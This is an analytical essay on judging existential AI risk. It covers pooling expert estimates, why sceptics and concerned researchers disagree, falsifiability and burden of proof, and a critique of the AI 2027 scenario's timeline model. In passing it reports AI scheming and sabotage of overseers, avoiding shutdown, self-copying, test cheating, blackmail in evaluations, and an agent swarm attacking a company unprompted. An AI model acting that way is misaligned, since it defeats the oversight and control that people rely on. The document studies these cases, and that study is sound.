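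Lohn's framework combines expert estimates of 15 and 20 percent into 4.2 percent because it treats complete ignorance as a starting probability of 50 percent. An expert who starts there and ends at 15 or 20 percent must have seen strong evidence against catastrophe. Combining the two independent bodies of evidence should therefore give a probability lower than either estimate.

Nobody has to start at one half, though, and for the death of everyone on Earth it is a strange place to start. Suppose both experts began at 1 percent, because most proposed catastrophes don't happen. Now 15 and 20 percent mean that each has seen strong evidence *for* catastrophe. Odds make the sum easy. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, 15 percent is 0.176 to 1, and 20 percent is 0.25 to 1. Each expert's evidence multiplied the starting odds by some factor, so the combined odds are

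0.176 × 0.25 × 99 = 4.37

which is a probability of about 81 percent. If both had started at 20 percent, the expert who still says 20 would have learned nothing, and the answer would be the other's 15.

The same two opinions from fully independent experts yield 4.2, 15 or 81 percent, depending on the experts' starting probability, which people almost never ask for. An assessor who wants to combine estimates has to ask each expert what their starting probability was and what changed it.

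The other assumptions matter as well:

| What the assessor assumes about the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has any evidence against, and the rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Neither is ignorant, with Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Neither is ignorant, with Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Each is only 30 percent reliable, with Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| They have judged the same evidence, and neither is ignorant | 17% | 17% |

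The last row uses logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging of the odds. Lohn recommends it when experts have read the same articles and come to different conclusions, because there is then no separate evidence to add up. Most people who give a probability of doom have read much the same arguments, so this will usually be the safest choice, and its answer lies between the two opinions. The 81 percent would require two experts with strong and completely separate evidence, so it is more useful as a warning about the method that produced it than as an estimate to quote.

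Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 percent. Another is 99 percent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 percent. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the rest and makes the tumour certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01 percent and assigns nearly everything else to ignorance, which is more sensible when the two doctors contradict each other.

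### Two more questions for any expert

Policymakers can follow Lohn's advice without doing this arithmetic. He suggests that they keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

An expert who gives a scenario a 10 percent probability but rates the evidence both for and against it as weak is mostly expressing ignorance. A single good experiment should change that estimate a lot, and it is reasonable to ask the expert which experiment would. An expert who also says 10 percent, but rates the evidence for the scenario as fairly strong and the evidence against it as very strong, has a settled view and should be able to point to the evidence on both sides.

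The answers are still opinions. Lohn concedes that people may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probabilities, since forecasters have had far more practice with probabilities. Plausibility is also easy to abuse. When there is no evidence either way, it is 100 percent for any claim, including an alien landing next year, so "highly plausible" can sound like a warning when it only reflects a lack of evidence.

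An assessment sheet helps to check the answers. If every row that a scenario depends on has a grade of 0 or 1, nobody has shown the basis for a high Belief in that route. Low grades don't lower the Plausibility. Only evidence against a step does, such as RAND's finding about nuclear warheads or a demonstration that immune cells can destroy mirror bacteria. The last row of Larsen's virus scenario, where the virus kills every human, has a grade of 0, so the Belief should be close to zero. The Plausibility depends on how much weight an epidemiologist would give to the isolated communities that the virus would have to reach.

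## Why researchers from different fields disagree about evidence

Lohn's advice to ask experts how strong the evidence is assumes that they agree on what counts as evidence. On AI risk they often don't, even after weeks of trying to understand one another. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and asked them to work out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

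Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All eleven members of the "concerned" group were specialists, recommended by the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The project used "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

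The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, though not necessarily because of anything the sceptics said. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap:

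| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| The participants were careless or misunderstood each other | Moderate evidence against it, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | It accounts for little of the gap |
| They expected different things in the long run | The groups were much closer over 1,000 years and a wider range of bad outcomes |
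| They had different views of the world in general | The arguments about AI often led back to these |

The groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause human extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

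The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting, and wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

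Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would be more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing. For a typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would on average close the gap by only about 1.2 points. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power, so news that changed one group's view would often not change the other's.

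The experiment involved twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either outlook is. But the results make it hard to believe that the two sides disagree simply because they haven't listened to each other.

### One incident, several readings

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came three years too late for those participants to consider, but it is the kind of real-world event the sceptics had asked for. Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from it.

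Some machine-learning researchers treat a present-day AI incident as a point on a trend. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a swarm of 700 agents that hacked a company to solve a problem. It quotes David Krueger, who runs a non-profit on large-scale AI risks. He points out that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and expects them to hand over more power as AI takes on more of the economy. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Kokotajlo argues that companies can't control the AI they have now, and that later systems will be smarter and harder to understand. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according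 to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Extrapolating from past trends has recently predicted AI capabilities well, but a catastrophe lies beyond the data. One researcher surveyed for Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* objected that extending the historical shrinking of transistors far enough would predict transistors smaller than the shortest physically meaningful length.

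Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, blames the people who ran the test, according to the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). The column adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the attack. The missing safeguards matter a good deal for judging whether a normally protected system would break out, but less for judging what the agents did once they could, which was to attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. So Mitchell and Kokotajlo can agree about every detail of the incident and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

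Vermeer, who led the RAND study of extinction routes, argues in a column that predictions of extinction look like forecasts but are really "prophecies", and that every one of them depends on untestable assumptions about how extinction would come about. A risk analyst wants a pathway whose steps someone can test. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack counts as a test of one early step.

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. Security researchers such as Guerrero-Saade, who called the doomsday scenarios "sci-fi", are used to an even quicker test, because an attack on a computer system either works or it doesn't. People trained that way will be unimpressed by a scenario without a demonstration, but only some steps of a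 scenario can be demonstrated, and the last step, the catastrophe itself, is not one of them.

Xing's doubts come from laboratory work. He told CNN that if a good design were enough, drug design would be very easy. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, although specialists picked them as the most promising. This is good evidence that biological designs often fail, but the comparison with weapons is not exact. A drug has to help patients without harming them, which is more than a weapon has to do, and the failure rate is for drugs developed by human teams.

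Soares and Yudkowsky reason from general principles. Soares told CNN that an AI would not have to be malevolent to make the world unlivable for people. It would do so by default if it had no concern for people and had any goal that more computers would serve. This argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent is likely to want resources and its own survival whatever its final goal is. Economists reason similarly when they predict, without knowing what a firm makes, that it will try to cut costs. But their prediction is supported by centuries of observing firms, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Xing called this kind of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving".

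Herbert Lin, a nuclear specialist, told CNN that programmers expect advances to continue without limit because they have had the seductive experience of making a machine spring to life. He may be right about some of them. But one could equally say that people who study nuclear weapons expect safeguards to hold because they have watched them hold for eighty years. Neither psychological explanation helps anyone judge whether the safeguards around AI will hold.

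### Can the warning be proved wrong?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make Khlaaf's objection at length against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that the book's theory predicts what a superintelligence will do but makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before it. They have an obvious interest in whether the theory is right, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

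Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange drives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. The book's website lists cases they think fit this, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all recognisably human, as you would expect from systems trained on human writing. They also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendliness reveals little about what is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

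We can use odds to judge this exchange. Suppose a test would catch a model in serious misbehaviour 20 percent of the time if the theory of strange drives is right, and 2 percent of the time if it is wrong. Catching a model misbehaving multiplies the odds on the theory by 10, while a well-behaved model multiplies them by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for the theory and good behaviour as weak evidence against it, but they can't dismiss good behaviour entirely. If the tests were independent, ten well-behaved models would cut the odds to about an eighth of what they were.

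Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. One reader of the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who train a system, may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers induce it earlier in a laboratory, people dismiss the result as artificial. If a critic rejects evidence from contrived tests and also cites the lack of incidents outside them, no evidence could prove the critic wrong before it is too late.

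Flat reassurances are also hard to test. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Someone could refute him by building one, but that is no more convenient than testing Soares's claim by building one and seeing whether anybody survives. Both writers need to make predictions about earlier systems. For example, Newport could name an ability that language-model agents will still lack in two years.

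Strict falsifiability also fits probabilities badly. If everyone is alive in 2036, Hubinger's 10 percent estimate won't have been refuted, because he gave survival a chance of about 90 percent. The odds that he was right, relative to someone who said there was no risk, would fall by only a tenth. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) proposes a more workable standard in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. For a forecast to be credible, the forecaster should state its assumptions and explain which observations would change it. Hubinger could meet that standard without waiting ten years, and so could anyone who puts the chance at zero.

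### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about who has to supply the evidence. Suppose testers give an AI agent 300 chances to break out of a closed environment and it never does.

Suppose an AI agent never breaks out in 300 trials. A scientist could not publish the claim that it tends to break out, because science guards against false claims by assuming that an effect doesn't exist until someone demonstrates it. A safety engineer who has to approve the agent would ask how bad the truth could be, given the same result. An agent that broke out in 1 percent of trials would still get through 300 without a breakout about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the result doesn't rule out a rate of nearly 1 percent. If customers run the agent 10,000 times a day, that rate would mean almost a hundred breakouts daily. To get the same assurance for a rate of one in a million, the testers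 would need about three million clean trials, and they would have to assume that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

| | Scientific rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The danger doesn't exist | The system isn't safe |
| Who must supply evidence | Whoever says there is a danger | Whoever wants to use the system |
| Verdict on 300 clean trials | Nobody has demonstrated a danger | Nobody has demonstrated safety |
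| Cost when the rule gives the wrong answer | People walk into a real danger | People go without something useful |

Aviation regulators use the safety rule. They expect a manufacturer to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and they would not approve a new design just because nobody has proved it will crash.

People have died because a drug was sold without enough evidence that it was safe, and because a useful vaccine was withdrawn over a rare harm. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, when nobody had shown that it harmed unborn children, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration held up approval because the applicant hadn't given her good enough evidence of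 safety. In 1999, the maker of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, withdrew it in the United States because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. That was reasonable in rich countries, where few children die of rotavirus, but the virus was killing several hundred thousand children a year worldwide, and most poor countries waited many years for a replacement.

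With AI, the scientific rule is the riskier one if a mistake can't be undone, because the demonstration it requires might be the catastrophe. The safety rule, applied strictly, would stop nearly every new model, along with whatever medical or scientific benefits those models would bring. This is because nobody can yet work out how often each part of an AI model fails and combine the results, as engineers do for an aeroplane. Critics of the safety rule add that a ban has dangers too and should face the same demand for proof.

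The two rules apply to different questions, so one person can use both. A virologist might refuse to say that AI will probably cause a lethal pandemic, because the evidence is thin, and also refuse to let an untested AI system run a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Readers should be suspicious of someone who switches rules depending on which side has to provide the evidence. A company does this when it wants proof of danger before it accepts regulation but treats the absence of accidents as proof of safety. A campaigner does it by demanding proof of safety from the company while offering no evidence that the proposed regulation would work.

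Even the safety rule needs something like a mechanism. Engineers show that a system is safe against hazards they have listed, such as fire or a loss of power. They can't test against Soares's superintelligence, which would cause harm by a route nobody has thought of. The practical response to unlisted hazards is to limit what a system can reach, which is why much of the argument over AI safety is about containment and shutdown.

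### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Some people think the sceptics are mostly uninformed, and Field's survey is the best-known evidence for this. He emailed 1,090 people who worked in AI or had published in it, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew terms from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, and whether they agreed with statements about risk.

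Sixty-three percent of the surveyed experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. The survey's abstract reports that only 21 percent had heard of it, which is too low. Experts who knew the safety terms worried more. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

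Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. AI safety terms also come from people who take the risk seriously. Similarly, someone who can explain the vocabulary of homeopathy is more likely than average to believe in it, but that is not evidence that homeopathy works.

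The make-up of the sample could also produce part of the link. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work. Suppose there are ten of them, all of whom know a term, and only one thinks the risks are overstated. Of 100 other experts, suppose 13 know the term and 45 percent think the risks are overstated, whether or not they know the term. Then about 30 percent of everyone who knows the term will call the risks overstated, against 45 percent of those who don't, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind.

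Field tested directly whether information changes opinions. Participants read one of four short texts, including an extract by Stuart Russell on alignment and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. The texts took under five minutes to read, so this was a weak test. The 80 hours that the forecasters spent in 2023 were a much stronger one, and the median sceptic moved by 0.02 percentage points. Those sceptics were mostly forecasters, not AI researchers, so the result may not carry over to AI researchers. Still, it counts against the idea that explaining the terms would settle much.

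Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that the worried don't understand the engineering, but that argument would have the same flaws as the one about the sceptics. The two groups also agreed on more than their public quarrels suggest. Seventy-seven percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent said people generally overstate those risks.

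### The arguments, premise by premise

In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the exact premise on which opposing arguments disagree. They used 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many of the best-known people in AI have appeared since 2018. Two AI models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model combined their work. The models then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and marked the premises that couldn't both be true. The conclusions conflicted in 82 percent of these pairs, compared with only 26 percent of the pairs on whether AI will harm human relationships.

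Some disagreements disappear once another is resolved. The table covers only the root disagreements, which don't depend on any other, and gives averages over the pairs.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Good AI systems would block attacks by bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI will improve gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
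| Current or past fact | Countermeasures have followed past breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the rest. So the guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causes and the future. Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate over relationships.

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow gradually, and expects everybody to have an AI assistant that filters out manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that lasting safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of errors for a century or more, with no second chance. In the models'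 analysis, their disagreement stems from three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether other AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk from which nobody recovers.

The models labelled the third question a factual one. But LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about every event in the history of technology and still disagree about whether that history is evidence for this case. The five categories that Koçak and colleagues use don't include disagreements about standards of evidence, so their method has to misclassify such disagreements or miss them. Rosenberg and colleagues, who could question their participants, found that standards of evidence were one of the main differences between them. Koçak and colleagues' study is also limited because Fridman chooses the guests, who may argue differently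 on a podcast than they think in private. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 sampled arguments, but they were checking whether the models had extracted the arguments properly, which is easier than judging where two arguments conflict.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated three objections from the press as premises and conclusions and judged all three inadequate. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the verdict isn't surprising, but anyone can check the reasoning.

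The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues answer that interest in present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. They also point to California's governor, who signed bills about fake images and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. This dispute is about priorities and has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

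The second objection is that the real danger comes from human failings, so people should work on those. The column that quotes Mitchell and Vermeer ends with this objection and the advice to watch AI's human handlers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim is true but useless. People would still need to find out which failings matter most, and that might well require studying the disaster scenarios.

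The third objection is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues divide these chances into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They argue that a superintelligence could copy itself, hack into weapons systems and talk people out of shutting it down. These abilities come largely from their definition of a superintelligence, so this part of their reply will persuade only people who already accept theoretical arguments. Their argument about the earlier period rests on things anyone can observe. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and no leading company joined the pause in 2023. The sceptics in Rosenberg's experiment could have accepted evidence of that kind.

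### What the disagreement itself proves

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of consensus about AI's danger as a warning sign. Two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI are outspoken about it, and the third dismisses it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They say almost all Manhattan Project scientists, by contrast, would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic.

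A closer comparison than war is what the physicists expected the first bomb to do, because in a war people would choose to use weapons whose effects they know. The physicists disagreed widely. Before the Trinity test, their guesses in a betting pool on the size of the explosion ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The result was about 20,000 tons.

An immature field isn't necessarily dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Consciousness researchers disagree about nearly everything, but their work endangers nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is different because companies can make it more powerful without understanding it. If that is true, it is a reason for concern by itself, and disagreement among AI researchers adds little. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this disagreement doesn't establish their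 thesis, but it is also a reason for them to be less confident. If the field is too immature for LeCun to know that AI will be safe, it is hard to see how anybody could know that superintelligence would kill everyone. Lawfare, in an article on their book, names three questions they leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

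Concluding that there is nothing solid to act on when experts disagree means, in practice, siding completely with the sceptics. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that the 2023 sceptics were right to put the risk at 0.12 percent, and gives a 10 percent chance that the concerned group was right to put it at 20 percent. The reader's own estimate should then be about 2.1 percent (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20), and nearly all of that comes from the view they think is probably wrong.

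Governments have also acted sensibly before the experts agreed. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, in September 1987. Scientists were still debating what had caused the hole over Antarctica, and the most important measurements became public about two weeks later. But chemists had worked out in 1974 how these gases could break down ozone, and laboratories had measured the reactions. The negotiators therefore had a mechanism with quantities, which is grade 2 or 3 on the scale used here, and affordable substitutes were on the way. It is fair to ask which of the disputed steps has that kind of support before adopting an expensive measure against AI risk.

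### Telling one kind of dispute from another

When two experts contradict each other, a reader can ask them four questions or look for the answers in their writing.

1. Do they mean the same outcome, by the same date? The groups in the 2023 experiment were 20 points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100 and 10 points apart on a wider set of disasters over a thousand years. If a gap shrinks when the question changes, part of the dispute was about which question to ask.
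2. What does each of them expect to see in the next year or two, or in a particular experiment? Larsen and Xing would probably give different odds that an AI could trick trained laboratory staff into work they shouldn't do. That is a dispute about facts, and somebody could run the trial.
3. If the result came out the way the other side predicts, how far would each of them move? Mitchell and Kokotajlo already have the result of one unplanned experiment and disagree about what it proves. Another incident of the same sort may not help, because the dispute is about standards of evidence. They would have to agree beforehand on what would count, for example a breakout with every safeguard switched on.
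4. If both accepted the same probability, would they still want different policies? Two people might both put the risk at 2 percent, and one might accept it for the sake of faster cures while the other would not. More research on AI won't settle that, because they disagree about values.

The answers to the fourth question can also show that a difference between estimates matters less than its size implies. One sceptic in the 2023 experiment wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high".

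## A full assessment: the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a good scenario to test because it gives specific dates and quantities, which people have disputed ever since it was published. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put it online on 3 April 2025 and warned that "much of this is guesswork".

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models, and in March another becomes a better programmer than any human. By September a model called Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than anyone alive, and it has begun to sabotage research that might expose or replace it. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this but no proof. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of managers and officials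 votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the American government's trusted adviser and takes charge of a fast-growing economy of robots. In 2028 it secretly allies with its Chinese counterpart. A public treaty replaces both with a joint system in 2029, and in mid-2030 that system kills humanity with biological weapons. In a second ending, the committee slows down and people stay in control.

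### Who wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo led the project. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he had worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might go. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

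Eli Lifland has researched how to make AI systems robust and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean was finishing a joint bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at Harvard, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls him a "budding expert in AI hardware". The fifth author, Scott Alexander, is a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote that announcement and rewrote the others' material for the scenario to make it readable.

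Together, the authors cover machine learning, forecasting and AI policy fairly well. None has a research record in virology or manufacturing, and the scenario's ending depends on both.

### The necessary steps

Most of the plot can go. Any close rival would serve as well as the Chinese one, so the story doesn't need the stolen model, and it doesn't need the whistleblower who tells the newspapers about Agent-4. Six steps remain:

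1. AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI company (March 2027). Software engineers can judge this.
2. AI takes over the rest of AI research (August 2027). This belongs to machine learning.
3. Progress becomes tens of times faster (late 2027). Machine learning researchers can judge part of this, and economists who study research productivity can judge the rest.
4. The system that does the research has aims its makers didn't intend, and nobody proves it in time. This is a question for alignment researchers and security specialists.
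5. A race keeps people from pausing. Political scientists and historians of arms races know most about this.
6. AI kills everyone (mid-2030). This needs virologists, epidemiologists, toxicologists and engineers, so it will have to become several rows.

The scenario's outcome doesn't depend on its dates, because the later steps could follow in the same way if AI took over coding in 2032. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely.

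### How the timeline model works

*AI 2027* gives a mathematical model for the date of the first step. The model is based on measurements by METR, which gives AI systems programming tasks and compares their performance with the time skilled people need for the same work. An AI's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes four times out of five. The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. According to *AI 2027*, METR found that horizons had doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and every four months since.

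The modellers then guess how long a horizon an AI would need to count as a "superhuman coder", which could do any programming task at an AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. Lifland guessed ten years of work, and another forecaster on the team guessed six weeks. The model extends the trend to that point and then brings the date forward, on the assumption that AI will speed up research along the way.

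Everything depends on how the trend continues. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Growth is superexponential if the doublings themselves get quicker, and there are endless ways that could happen. The modellers chose one in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

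*t* = (*T* / *a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*)

Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, which is about six weeks of full-time work. If each takes 4.5 months, the whole climb takes 45 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10 percent shorter, it takes 45 × (1 − 0.9^10), or 29 months. Ten years of work needs about 16.3 doublings. These are the resulting dates, counting from April 2025 and leaving out any help that AI gives to research:

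| Time per doubling | AI handles six-week tasks | AI handles ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | February 2031 | October 2034 |
| 4.5 months, constant | January 2029 | May 2031 |
| 4.5 months, then 10 percent shorter each time | September 2027 | May 2028 |

Only one of the six dates falls in 2027. Someone who doubts the 10 percent figure has little reason to expect the scenario to happen on schedule, unless AI by itself greatly speeds up research.

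### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, who had earlier reviewed the papers on diamondoid machines, published a long critique of the model and its code. titotal objected mainly to that 10 percent. The modellers gave this curve a probability of about 40 percent, offered few arguments for its particular shape, and used the same 10 percent in every simulation, without allowing for uncertainty in the figure.

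Oddly, the curve also reaches an infinite horizon within a fixed time, wherever it starts. As *n* grows, the last part of the formula shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed *T* / *a*, which is 45 months here. If the best AI in April 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, reaching six-week tasks would need nearly 46 doublings, which would take 17 years at a constant pace. With shrinking doubling times it would take just under 45 months, only 15 months longer than from the real starting point. Someone who tried this in the full simulation found that the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

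titotal acknowledged that a curve that breaks down eventually can still be a good approximation for a few years, but METR's 11 data points couldn't show that this one was. titotal fitted it to those points, then fitted another accelerating curve that matched them just as well. By 2030, the first curve gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a horizon of a few months.

There were more obvious mistakes too. The modellers preferred a second method, which begins by estimating when AI will match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to the scores on those tasks, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. The chart on the website, which Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction, didn't come from the model.

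### Lifland's reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. Lifland agreed that the chart was unrepresentative, dropped one of the arguments for the accelerating curve, and promised to make clear that the forecasters had adjusted the dates themselves. A revised model, which he had already been working on, treated the 10 percent as uncertain. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but it still put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40 percent.

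He held to his main point, that a forecaster who uses only what the data can establish has to leave out things that obviously matter, such as AI's help with research. He also defended the accelerating curve. He argued that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years seems much easier than going from one day to ten, because somebody who can run a century-long project has presumably learned whatever a longer one requires. He estimated that a reader who rejected this idea entirely but accepted the rest should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10 percent.

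titotal replied that the intuition comes from people. Near its limit the curve takes AI from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and nothing obvious could cause that, since nobody can add much computing power or data in five weeks.

Later measurements show that the fast pace titotal suspected of being a blip had continued into February 2026. By then, ten months after the starting date, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of 40 minutes, a constant 4.5-month doubling time 70 minutes, and a shrinking doubling time 78 minutes. METR measured 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that month. Even the best result doesn't show which of the two faster curves is right, because they hardly differ until later. Nobody could have chosen between them in 2025 for the same reason.

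### The year came first

According to Kokotajlo, he and his colleagues set the story in 2027 because that was his median forecast for human-level AI when they began, based on arguments about training AI agents and a crude early version of their forecasting model. They then developed the scenario and the supporting papers side by side for months. The finished model, along with new evidence, moved his median to 2028. They kept 2027 because rewriting would have taken a lot of time and, in his view, changed none of the implications. A note on the site now explains that 2027 was his single most likely year by then, not his median. He says they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

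The model therefore didn't produce the date but served as an imperfect check that could have changed it. Lifland says he tried not to tune the inputs to what he already believed but probably did to some extent, and he estimates that the timeline work got about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. Of the other supporting papers, the forecast of computing power was used directly in the scenario, and an early version of the paper on AI goals determined Agent-4's goals.

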